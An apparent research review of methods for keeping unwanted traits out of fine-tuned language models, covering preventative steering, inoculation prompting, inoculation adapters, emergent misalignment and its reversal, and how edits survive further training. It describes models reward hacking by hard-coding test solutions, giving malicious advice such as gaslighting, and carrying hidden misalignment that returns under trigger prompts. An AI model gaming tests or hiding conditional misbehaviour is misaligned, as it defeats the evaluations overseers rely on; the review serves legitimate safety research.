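Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied the method in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their main training set consisted of malicious replies to ordinary questions. In one example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the reply recommends gaslighting and isolating them. The procedure has four steps:

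1. The researcher extracts a persona vector v for "evil" from the original model.
2. During fine-tuning, the software adds εv to the residual stream at layer 20 for every token, where ε sets the strength.
3. The model predicts the training text from these steered activations, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The vector itself stays fixed.
4. After training, the researcher discards the vector and runs the model with its new weights.

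The usual explanation is that the vector supplies part of what the training examples call for, which leaves less for the weights to learn. Suppose the weights produce an amount a of the trait and the training examples call for an amount of 1. With steering, the training error is

error = (a + ε − 1)²

Gradient descent reduces the error to zero by moving a to 1 − ε. The results below are for a model that starts at a = 0.

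| Steering strength ε | Error before training | Value of a after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

At a strength of 1, the vector supplies exactly as much of the trait as is needed to match the training examples, so the weights don't change. At 1.5 it supplies too much, so training compensates by pushing a, the weights' own contribution to the trait, below zero, and the finished model has less of the trait than the original. The final value of a doesn't depend on its starting value, so the same steering would remove a trait that the model already had.

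Grant and colleagues found all three effects in the real model. The training error fell until ε reached 0.75, then rose as ε increased further. After training, the evil score was 91.7 out of 100 without steering, 63.3 at a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. They also continued training a model that had already learned the trait, using the same malicious data. Steering at a strength of 2 left it 61 points less evil than ordinary training did.

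In the experiment, even at a steering strength of 1, the model learned more than two-thirds as much of the trait as it did without steering. The one-number example is too simple to account for this, because it implies that the weights should learn none of the trait at the strength where the error is lowest, which was 0.75. A persona vector is an average direction, and the weights can evidently learn to produce malicious replies in ways that the vector doesn't supply.

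### Evidence from the training signal

To see how steering affects training, Grant and colleagues calculated the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations at layer 20 and compared it with the evil vector. Without steering, the average cosine between the two was 0.0122, so training pushed the activations towards evil. With steering at a strength of 2, the cosine was −0.0214, so training pushed them away. These cosines are small because activations have thousands of dimensions and most of the training signal is unrelated to evil. After training, even with the vector removed, the steered model's activations were further from evil than the original model's.

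The team then tested whether this push matters by altering it directly, without a steering vector. One pass of ordinary training on the malicious data produced an evil score of 90.0. When they forced the component of the training signal along the evil vector to point away from evil, the score was 0.5. When they forced it towards evil during training on harmless data, the score rose from zero to 97.7. Doing the same along a random direction had no effect.

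However, the push along this one direction doesn't fully explain the protection. Deleting that component of the training signal left the evil score at 89.6, so the model learned the trait just as well without it. Deleting it during preventative steering raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, which only weakened the protection. These tests covered a single pass, because forcing the signal for longer made the output incoherent.

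### Where it fails

Strong steering during training can also stop a model from learning harmless habits. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious training replies in capital letters and tested whether a steered model could still learn to write in capitals. Without steering, 99.4% of the text was in capitals. At a strength of 2, only 50.8% was, and at 3 or above the steering almost eliminated the evil trait but also blocked the capitals. A developer who wants to block an unwanted trait but keep a useful skill therefore has to test both.

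How well the method works also depends on the trait and the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Qwen3-4B, it barely changed hallucination (99.2 to 98.5), although steering at the same strength cut a habit of talking like a pirate from 95.2 to 2.5. The hallucination failure on Qwen3-4B was partly predictable from the training signal, which already pointed away from the trait before any steering. But on Qwen2.5-7B, the vector shifted the signal strongly and still gave little protection.

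The choice of vector also matters. A random vector of the same length as the evil one left 98% of the evil trait in place, so disturbing the activations is not enough to keep the trait out. The evil vector reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2 at a strength of 5. The sycophancy vector had much less effect on evil, leaving it at 81.4. Grant and colleagues had predicted this asymmetry from the training signal before they trained either model.

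### Teaching new facts

Malicious replies are an extreme case. A more common problem arises when a developer trains a model on new facts. The model's earlier training supports a new fact no more than it supports an invented one, so the model can either learn the specific facts or become more likely to state things that its training doesn't support.

In a 2025 experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events later than its training data, each rewritten as 20 short conversations. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. To counter this, the researchers either added the hallucination vector during fine-tuning or subtracted it from the finished model while it ran, increasing the strength until the hallucination score returned to its original level of about 20.

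When both methods had reached the same trait score, the model trained with preventative steering answered 79% of the new-fact questions correctly, compared with 37% for the model steered at run time. The matched trait scores make this comparison more informative than most. Subtracting the vector at run time also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while preventative steering hardly changed them. Discouraging invention at run time may also discourage the model from stating facts it has only recently learned. With preventative steering, the weights could learn those facts while the vector provided part of the model's willingness to state them.

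The weak results on hallucination from Grant and colleagues are compatible with this success. Grant and colleagues trained models on replies that deliberately showed the trait and steered only one layer, while the fact-learning experiment used true statements and steered every layer. The fact-learning task was therefore easier and the intervention more extensive, so we can infer little from it about steering on data in which most answers are invented.

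The same researchers also tested preventative steering on two clean datasets, one of ordinary medical answers and one of answers the model had written itself. Without steering, neither dataset made the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. With steering, evil stayed at zero, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, and MMLU scores barely changed. The one-number example also predicts this result, because any amount of the trait that steering adds is too much when the data require none. Preventative steering therefore changes the model even when the data are clean, in a direction that most developers would welcome. But MMLU does not measure whether the model has also become reluctant to answer questions or to agree with users who are right.

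### Asking for the trait in words

Inoculation prompting works on the same principle but uses an instruction instead of a vector. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leaves the replies as they are, and omits the request after training. In Anthropic's example, the training data shows a model cheating on programming tests, and the developer adds an instruction to "hard-code the solution to pass the tests". The cheating then follows from the request, so training puts less pressure on the model to cheat in general. Unlike preventative steering, inoculation prompting doesn't require access to activations, so a customer of a commercial fine-tuning service can use it.

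Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics solutions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered general questions in English but still often used capitals. When they instead added an instruction about capitals, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

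They also used the method against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each. One dataset was harmless and contained only unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the weights to change. They tested this by teaching a Qwen model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on this association worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it, so an instruction has to bring out the trait in the model to be effective. This may also explain why presenting insecure code as educational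 prevented emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, since a request for flawed examples makes the flaws unsurprising. The same framing did not prevent it in Nadaf's Qwen model.

#### How prompts and vectors compare

Grant and colleagues compared inoculation prompting with preventative steering at strengths that let the model learn about half as much capitalization as it would without protection. The evil score was 91.9 after unprotected training, 31.5 with inoculation prompting and 37.5 with preventative steering. Their version of inoculation prompting chose one of three instructions at random for each example, which made it weaker. The sycophancy score was 94.1 without protection, 41.1 with the random choice and 5.6 on average with a single fixed instruction.

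The methods differed much more when the model already had the trait. In the experiment where steering removed 61 points of evil relative to ordinary training, inoculation with the three instructions removed 0.7. In a more mildly evil model, single instructions removed less than 9 points, while steering lowered the score from 34.3 to 2.1. This may be because inoculation reduced the training signal's push towards evil nearly to zero, while steering reversed it. Inoculation also lowered the training error, as the usual explanation predicts, but steering at a strength of 2 raised it. The instruction shifts the model about as far towards the trait as the examples require, whereas a strong vector shifts it too far, and training then has to move it back.

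Inoculation prompting protected some other models better than preventative steering did. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the evil score to 0.9, while preventative steering left it at 55.8, although the strengths of the two methods were less closely matched there. So preventative steering is the better choice for removing a trait a model already has, but it isn't generally better at preventing a new one.

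### Removing a concept or attaching an adapter

Two other methods intervene only during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning, the opposite of preventative steering, removes the directions associated with an unwanted concept from the activations, so the model has to learn the task without them. An inoculation adapter is a small LoRA that produces the unwanted trait. The developer attaches it during training and discards it afterward.

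| Method | Change during training | What the developer drops before use |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | Adds the trait's vector to the activations | The vector |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a request for the trait to the prompts | The request |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Removes the trait's directions from the activations and the training signal | The removal step |
| Inoculation adapter | Adds a frozen LoRA that produces the trait | The frozen LoRA |

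Concept ablation may sometimes act as preventative steering, because removing a negative component along a trait's direction moves the activation towards the trait. For example, removing a component of −0.3 moves it by 0.3. Researchers tested this on two models by separating the change to the activations from the change to the training signal. In one model, changing only the activations worked nearly as well as the full method. In the other, this had no effect, and changing only the training signal recovered most of the benefit. The researchers did not establish what determines which change matters more.

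*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared all four methods in nine set-ups. Each training set combined a trait to keep with one to block, both of which spread beyond the training examples. This is a stricter test than blocking emergent misalignment alone, because a method that limits all generalization would fail it. In one set-up, the data contained reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the aim was a model that answered in French but did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers took 5,000 general conversations, had another model add flagrant misalignment to the replies, and trained an adapter on them. They froze this adapter, trained a second one on the French sports advice with both attached, and kept only the second.

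In that set-up, the method reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did and retained about as much French. On average across all nine set-ups, the basic version blocked unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. A version that learned to vary the frozen adapter's strength from token to token kept about as much of the wanted traits as preventative steering did and blocked more of the unwanted ones. Concept ablation did worse than these methods on average. Riché and colleagues caution that the confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the adapters' advantage is uncertain.

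Inoculation adapters and preventative steering have their clearest advantage over inoculation prompting with traits that a model can't or won't show on request. Riché and colleagues trained one model on French text written in a cipher it did not know, so no instruction could make it use the cipher beforehand. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even though all the French it saw during training was encoded. Inoculation prompting failed to block the cipher, and it also failed to block hate speech in a model whose safety training made it refuse the instruction. Preventative steering worked in two of the three set-ups of this kind, but not for sycophancy in a base model.

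A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, and an adapter for an unrelated trait gave only some. Adapters trained on examples that closely matched the task data did not block traits significantly better than adapters trained on other data, so a developer could reuse one adapter for several training runs.

### Traits that return

A model can score well after inoculation and still show the trait when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" brought out broad misalignment in inoculated models, although it had not appeared in training and asks only for bad code. Riché and colleagues found that even "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could bring the trait back, as could harmless sentences containing the word "evil". A developer who tested only with the usual system prompt would miss these failures.

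In such cases, the model has learned to show the trait only under certain conditions. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined which prompts bring a trait back, using two behaviours and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The most effective prompts put the model into an internal state close to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning, so a filter that looks for suspicious words would probably miss some of these prompts. The evidence is correlational, so the internal state may not cause the trait to return.

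Preventative steering doesn't add an instruction during training, so a user has none to restore. In a 2026 comparison, researchers put the inoculation instruction back after training, and it usually brought out less of the trait in models trained with preventative steering than in inoculated ones. For example, they trained a small Gemma model on mathematics conversations in which the user was always right, then measured how often it agreed with wrong answers. Preventative steering produced less sycophancy than inoculation, with or without the instruction, and did not reduce mathematical accuracy. When they trained on reward hacking, meaning scoring well without doing the intended task, the two methods left about equal amounts of conditional misalignment.

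A commenter pointed out weaknesses in the misalignment results. The researchers measured misalignment with eight questions that Betley's group chose after seeing the answers, and repeating those questions does not provide more independent evidence. The effects were also small. Without protection, the models gave misaligned answers only 1.4% of the time after training on reward hacking and 2.6% after training on obvious lies, so a fall to zero might not be statistically significant. The objection is convincing for these two tests, but does not apply to the sycophancy result, which used different questions. On sycophancy, however, preventative steering beat inoculation only with a vector built from prompts specific to the mathematics task, and did worse with a more general sycophancy vector.

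Preventative steering can also leave a trait conditional on context. Grant and colleagues found that most of the evil left after either method disappeared when they tested the model with a system prompt different from the one used in training. A low score in one context may therefore be weak evidence of a low score in another. Inoculation adapters did better in tests by Riché and colleagues. The basic version added no new triggers in three set-ups, though the version with variable strength added some weak ones. An automated search through long conversations also found no prompts that made these models more misaligned than the original, but the team considers this weak evidence.

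### Use in large-scale training

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small models. Riché and colleagues cite a result closer to commercial practice from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning. They also warn that, because the model writes its own training answers in reinforcement learning, an instruction to cheat can lead it to explore more ways of cheating.

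In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic have since argued that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large training runs and will probably become harder to eliminate as models improve. They advise AI companies to look for flaws in training tasks and monitor training transcripts, and to use techniques such as inoculation prompting to limit the damage from any cheating they miss. They do not say which released models, if any, Anthropic trained with inoculation prompting.

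### A safety audit of preventative steering

Earlier tests of preventative steering checked whether it preserved general knowledge but not whether it affected refusals. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) examined its effect on refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned each model on data showing either sycophancy or hallucination while adding the matching vector at one layer, using 13 strengths from 0 to 3.

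They used three safety tests. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, and StrongREJECT also scores how useful its harmful replies are. They also used a set of unsafe prompts from XSTest and recorded how often the model complied fully. The table gives the HarmBench results and the trait scores that remained at the highest steering strength. Without steering, the fine-tuned models had trait scores between 89 and 100.

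| Trait and model | Trait score at strength 3 | Harmful compliance at strength 0 | Harmful compliance at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 48% | 48% |

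The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusals occurred at strengths up to 1.25, where every model still had a hallucination score above 96. The change was not visible in MMLU, which varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series, or in coherence, which stayed level or rose slightly. The vector may affect refusals because a model that avoids inventing an answer often has to decline the question, but the audit did not test this explanation.

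The change mostly made the models safer, though partly by repairing damage from fine-tuning. Before any steering, the models trained on hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than those trained on sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened refusals and that steering counteracted this. Even with steering, Qwen2.5-7B complied with roughly 25–30% of the unsafe prompts on XSTest, and Qwen2.5-14B with 37–43%. Llama's harmful compliance on HarmBench fell to a low of 14.5% at a steering strength of 2.25, then rose at higher strengths.

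With the sycophancy vector, compliance moved in different directions on different safety tests. In Llama, it rose on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on XSTest. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell on HarmBench and from 17% to 5% on StrongREJECT, but rose slightly on XSTest. In Qwen2.5-14B, it ended where it began on HarmBench, fell from 67% to 61% on StrongREJECT, and rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest, so a developer who ran only HarmBench would have seen no effect on safety.

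Each result comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences, such as Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9%, could be due to chance. The falls of 39 to 85 points with the hallucination vector are much less likely to be, especially as they appear in all three models. For Qwen2.5-14B, the team chose layers by scaling up those used for the smaller Qwen model instead of testing alternatives, so a better layer might have given different results.

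The audit also cannot show whether steering during training is better than steering at run time. Tang and colleagues tested run-time steering by subtracting the vectors from the original models, whose trait scores were between 4 and 34. They used preventative steering on data that raised the scores to at least 89, so run-time steering had much less of each trait to remove. It brought every score below 6, though subtracting the hallucination vector cut Llama's coherence to 40%. The team did not run the safety tests on the models steered at run time. They also did not measure how often any model refused harmless requests, so some of the apparent improvement in safety may come from models refusing more requests of all kinds.

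## What survives further training

Developers often train a finished model again. A company that downloads an open model may fine-tune it on its own documents, and the original developer may update it before the next release. This training can reverse an earlier edit to the weights, or it can leave the edit in place and restore the old behaviour by changing other weights.

### Embedded steering after routine training

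Glass and colleagues examined the weights and behaviour of five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They built steering into the weights to make two versions of each model. On average, one version refused 6% of harmful requests, down from 90%, and the other gave answers of 61 tokens, down from 108.

They then trained every edited model further, in two separate ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Reinforcement learning used prompts from an Anthropic dataset of conversations, with a separate reward model scoring the replies. The team did not choose either dataset to undo the edits, but both kinds of training worked slightly against the first edit. About 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples, or roughly 260, are refusals, and the reward model gives low scores to harmful replies.

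To measure how much of each edit's effect remained, the team defined a preservation score:

preservation = (original − after training) / (original − edited)

The three values are refusal rates or average answer lengths. A score of 1 means the whole effect remained, 0 means the model returned to its original behaviour, and a score above 1 means further training strengthened the effect. For example, Llama-3-8B originally refused 98% of harmful requests, then 4% after the edit and 45% after supervised fine-tuning. Its score is (0.98 − 0.45) / (0.98 − 0.04) = 0.56, so slightly more than half of the effect remained.

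| Model | Refusal, supervised | Refusal, reinforcement | Brevity, supervised | Brevity, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

After supervised fine-tuning, an average of 31% of the change in refusal and 73% of the change in brevity remained. Nearly all of both remained after reinforcement learning. For brevity, the three Llama models kept the whole effect after fine-tuning, Qwen lost most of it and SOLAR lost all of it, so no model was close to the 73% average. Qwen's loss was large as a percentage but small in tokens, because its answers were short to begin with. The edit had cut them from 31 tokens to 17, and fine-tuning added back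 ten.

Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two behaviours to the training data, because OpenOrca contains refusals but little that directly contradicts brevity. This explanation fits the averages but doesn't account for SOLAR's answers returning to their original length. They also didn't vary the share of refusals in the data, which would have tested it directly.

#### Comparing with unedited models

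The preservation score compares a model with its own original version, so it also includes changes that the same training would have made to an unedited model. Glass and colleagues trained unedited copies to measure those changes. Supervised fine-tuning raised the copies' average refusal rate only from 90% to 94%, so most of the much larger rise in the edited models came from losing the edit's effect.

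The controls change how some individual results should be interpreted. Fine-tuning raised the unedited SOLAR's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, while the edited SOLAR refused 62% of requests after the same training. Its refusal rate was therefore still 17 percentage points lower than the unedited model's, although its preservation score of −0.04 suggests that none of the edit's effect survived.

The brevity edit looks less durable when compared with the controls. Reinforcement learning shortened the unedited models' answers from 108 tokens to 96, and the edited models' answers were 59 tokens long after the same training. The gap between edited and unedited models shrank from 47 tokens to 37, so about 77% of the effect remained, compared with 103% by the preservation score. Glass and colleagues report no such control for brevity after supervised fine-tuning. Some of the apparent durability in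 the Llama models may be due to OpenOrca teaching models to give shorter answers.

#### Why the experiment cannot rank the training methods

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differed in their data and settings, so the results don't establish that reinforcement learning itself disturbs embedded steering less. Supervised fine-tuning ran for 1,024 updates, compared with about 420 for reinforcement learning, and its learning rate was ten times as high. It also opposed the refusal edit more directly, because it gave the models written refusals to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a model had to produce a refusal itself before the reward model could score it, and the edited models seldom refused.

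Glass and colleagues make no formal comparison for this reason. A fair test would use the same prompts, match how far each method moves an unedited model, and run each condition several times. The team repeated only one condition, reinforcement learning on the Qwen model with reduced refusals, and the refusal rate stayed between 13% and 16%. The edit was stable in that condition, so the repeats give little indication of how much results vary after supervised fine-tuning.

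### How behaviour returns around an intact edit

Further training left the edits themselves almost untouched, even where the original behaviour had largely returned. If E is the change that the edit made to the weights and U is the change that later training made, the fraction of the edit that training reversed is

reversal = −(U · E) / (E · E)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Across all 20 runs, the average reversal was 0.09% and the highest was 0.79%. A second measure tracked how much of the steering direction's original strength had returned to the edited matrices, and it stayed below 2% in every run. It had no significant correlation with how much of the behaviour had returned.

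A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's wordiness is

w₁ + 10w₂

and the original weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so its wordiness is 1. An edit sets w₁ to zero, and the wordiness falls to zero. A developer then fine-tunes the model on data that call for a wordiness of 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect, so it raises w₁ to about 0.01 and w₂ to about 0.1. The model is now as wordy as before, but training has reversed only 1% of the edit. It restored the behaviour mostly through a weight that the edit had not touched.

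Real models have many such routes. An edited model may still be able to behave in the old way, and Glass and colleagues suggest that it may recover the behaviour by relying on other components that already support it. They did not trace these components, so the recovery may also have required new ones. They measured only the matrices they had edited, and the relevant changes could be elsewhere. Within those matrices, training changed the weights almost three times as much along the steering direction as along a random one, but in a pattern that did little to cancel the edit.

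Checking that the edit is still in the model file therefore does not confirm that the trait change still works. Repeating the edit may not help either, because Glass and colleagues expect that behaviour which has returned by another route no longer depends on the original direction. They did not test this by steering the retrained models again. They recommend testing the behaviour after every round of training. Their experiments changed all the weights, so the results don't show whether LoRA, which is more common in practice, would disturb the behaviour less.

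### Traits learned in training

Traits that a model learned through ordinary training can also fade. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests before release, and *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how well refusal survived fine-tuning on harmless data in seven of them. General instruction datasets weakened refusal the most. LoRA training on Alpaca weakened it in all 21 runs and raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. Of two similar datasets, Dolly weakened refusal in 18 of 21 runs and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21. Training on narrower tasks usually changed compliance by only a few points, but the mathematics problems in GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

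In experiments by Glass and colleagues, unedited models still refused requests after training on OpenOrca, possibly because that dataset contains refusals. So whether either kind of trait survives seems to depend heavily on what the new data contain.

Results also vary with the random seed. When the researchers repeated a LoRA run with the same model and dataset but a different seed, harmful compliance typically differed by 5 points and in one case by 26. Most of the preservation scores in the table come from single runs, so variation of that size could change how some models rank.

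Traits from a model's original training may last longer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text in this first stage to make models more or less aligned. The difference survived the training that turns a model into an assistant, and a further round on multiple-choice questions and Python code. During that further round, misalignment generally stayed at the level it had reached by the end of assistant training, although earlier research had suggested that behaviour acquired in one stage tends to revert during the next. The round was a fairly mild test, because neither the questions nor the code directly opposed the trait.

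### Undoing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is also a trained-in trait, but developers want to remove it. At first, it seemed very easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 training steps, with fewer than 150 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

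The recovery was less complete on a broader set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour became less frequent, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on good examples from another field seems to suppress the broad misbehaviour without fully removing the narrow habit that caused it.

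#### Which good examples work

Askin and colleagues tested more systematically whether the good examples have to resemble the bad ones. They used 12 training sets, each combining a subject with a task, and each set had a harmful and a harmless version with the same prompts. They misaligned a model on each harmful set, then fine-tuned each of the 12 resulting models on each of the 12 harmless sets. They ran all 144 combinations for each of three models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

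After most combinations of harmful and good training sets, misalignment on a separate set of 240 prompts was close to zero, whichever harmful set had caused it. For example, a model misaligned by bad medical advice could recover by learning to summarize texts about sport. Misalignment had spread much less evenly than recovery did. The original models' extensive safety training may explain the difference, because good examples only have to bring back behaviour the models had already learned.

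Every run in the grid used 4,100 harmless examples, almost 30 times as many as GPT-4o needed, so the grid does not show how quickly a model recovers. Harmless examples from almost any of these fields removed misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but Askin and colleagues did not test prompts designed to bring the trait back.

#### The effect of answer length

*An Emergent Mirage* initially found even faster recovery. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the opposite sequence, starting with safe advice. The training data consisted of 6,000 questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured misalignment by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. The misaligned model largely recovered within 40 safe examples. It then stayed aligned through the second round of risky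 advice, so the brief correction seemed to have prevented misalignment from returning.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the apparent immunity disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the recovered model again. According to the paper's abstract, the rapid recovery also largely disappeared. The results section is less clear, since it still describes realignment after the lengths were matched and gives no new figure for the number of examples required. Answer length probably explains much of the apparently instant and lasting recovery, but good examples still seem able to reverse misalignment.

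The researchers did not establish how length had this effect. They report similar trends with bad medical advice, but they used only one model, so the finding does not prove that GPT-4o's recovery was also an artefact. Still, a test of realignment should match good and bad answers by length as well as subject.

#### Misalignment that remains hidden

A model can also pass the usual tests after realignment and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the data that misaligned it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, 0.41% of them were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction.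 GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

The 0.41% rate is very low. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three models, so it amounts to about ten answers out of 2,400, and most of those came from two of the questions. The pattern is more convincing than the rate because it also appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and after training on a different set of harmless conversations. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment remained even after about 43,000 harmless examples.

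Training on good examples afterwards still worked much better than mixing them with the bad ones. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture containing only 20% insecure code, the model also looked aligned on ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when given the Python instruction. A developer who discovers bad data after training can therefore remove most of the effect with further training, but should test the result with prompts that resemble the bad data.

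### Why a lost trait may return quickly

Training that removes a trait may leave a model ready to relearn it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived an equation for how fine-tuning changes the probability s that a model's reply shows a given trait. In the simplest case, where replies are one token long and learning one token does not affect the others, each training step changes s in proportion to

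s(1 − s)[−s·c₊ + (1 − s)·c₋ + d]

Here c₊ measures how concentrated the model's probability is among replies that show the trait. It equals 1 if there is only one such reply, and 0.25 if there are four equally likely ones. Similarly, c₋ measures the concentration among all other replies. The last term, d, is positive if the new training data resemble replies with the trait more than replies without it. Huang and colleagues call d the driving force and the other two terms in the brackets the rebound force.

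Suppose 90% of a model's replies show the trait, the other 10% are spread evenly over ten possibilities, and the new data favour neither side, so d is zero. If the model always expresses the trait with the same reply, the expression equals 0.09 × (−0.9 + 0.01), or about −0.08. With four equally likely replies it is about −0.02, so the trait fades a quarter as fast. A model should therefore lose a trait more easily if it learned the trait from repetitive examples. Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of the safety training data and found changes consistent with this prediction.

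The rebound force in the equation can also push s up when s is low. This may be one reason strongly misaligned models recover so easily.

Huang and colleagues also predicted that earlier training would speed up later relearning. Even after the behaviour has faded, the model may retain information about which replies express the trait, so similar examples have a stronger effect when they appear again. They found faster relearning in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of generated text. The derivation covers small training steps and assumes that the influence of examples on each other stays roughly constant, so it may not hold for long training runs. If it does, a model with a low trait score after retraining can still relearn the trait faster than a model that never had it.

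### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows whether a trait lasts longer when a developer steers it into the weights or trains it in. Glass and colleagues studied embedded steering, the studies of emergent misalignment examined trained models, and neither compared the two methods on the same behaviour. The results are hard to compare across studies because the traits, models and later training data all differed. For instance, training on OpenOrca removed 69% of a refusal edit's effect, and training on a few thousand good examples removed nearly all emergent misalignment, but the good examples opposed the misalignment far more directly than OpenOrca opposed the edit.

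A direct test would use three copies of one model. A developer could embed brevity in the first, fine-tune the second on short answers until both averaged 60 tokens, and leave the third unedited. All three would then go through the same further training, repeated several times with different random seeds. Afterward, the developer would measure how much each altered copy still differed from the unedited one in answer length. The same design would work for sycophancy or honesty, with some test prompts that resemble the data used to produce the trait. Until someone runs such a test, there is no good basis for choosing between the two methods for durability.

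### Recomputing a vector after each update

Steering at run time avoids part of the problem, because the operator can extract a new vector from the updated model. For this reason, Glass and colleagues prefer run-time steering to embedded steering wherever the operator can intervene in the activations. Extraction takes minutes, so repeating it after every update adds little to the training time.

A steering vector may still work after the model is trained further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from early checkpoints in the original training of OLMo-3-7B, and these vectors steered the finished assistant even after all the later stages of training.

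*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the direction associated with refusal tends to drift during instruction fine-tuning, and that limiting the drift preserved more of the model's safety. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also change both the layer and the token position at which researchers find the refusal direction. After fine-tuning, an operator should therefore choose the vector, layer and strength again and repeat the tests for side effects.

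Extracting a steering vector can also fail if further training has made it hard to get one of the two contrasting kinds of answer from the model. Zeng and colleagues mapped which traits two models express, suppress or resist, but did not determine whether such a map still holds after fine-tuning. Recomputing the vector also helps only while the operator controls how the model runs. Someone who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them gets no steering unless the provider has built it into the weights, and can leave out any vector supplied alongside them.

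## What survives long conversations and contrary prompts

A trait can also fade while the weights stay fixed. A chatbot instructed to be candid may become more flattering over twenty messages, or drop its character as soon as a user asks it to.

A steering vector acts directly only on the tokens to which the operator adds it, but it influences later tokens in two ways. The model takes into account the text that the vector helped produce. Through attention, it also uses cached intermediate results from earlier tokens, including results that the vector altered. A change to the weights affects every token, but each reply also depends on the conversation, which may counteract the change.

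If a user mentions hating jazz, the remark can affect the answer to each later question differently while it is in the model's context. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) explains that a fixed vector storing the remark's average effect keeps only the part that is the same for every later question. Vectors are therefore better suited to general dispositions, such as candour, than to specific facts.

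### Persona drift and activation capping

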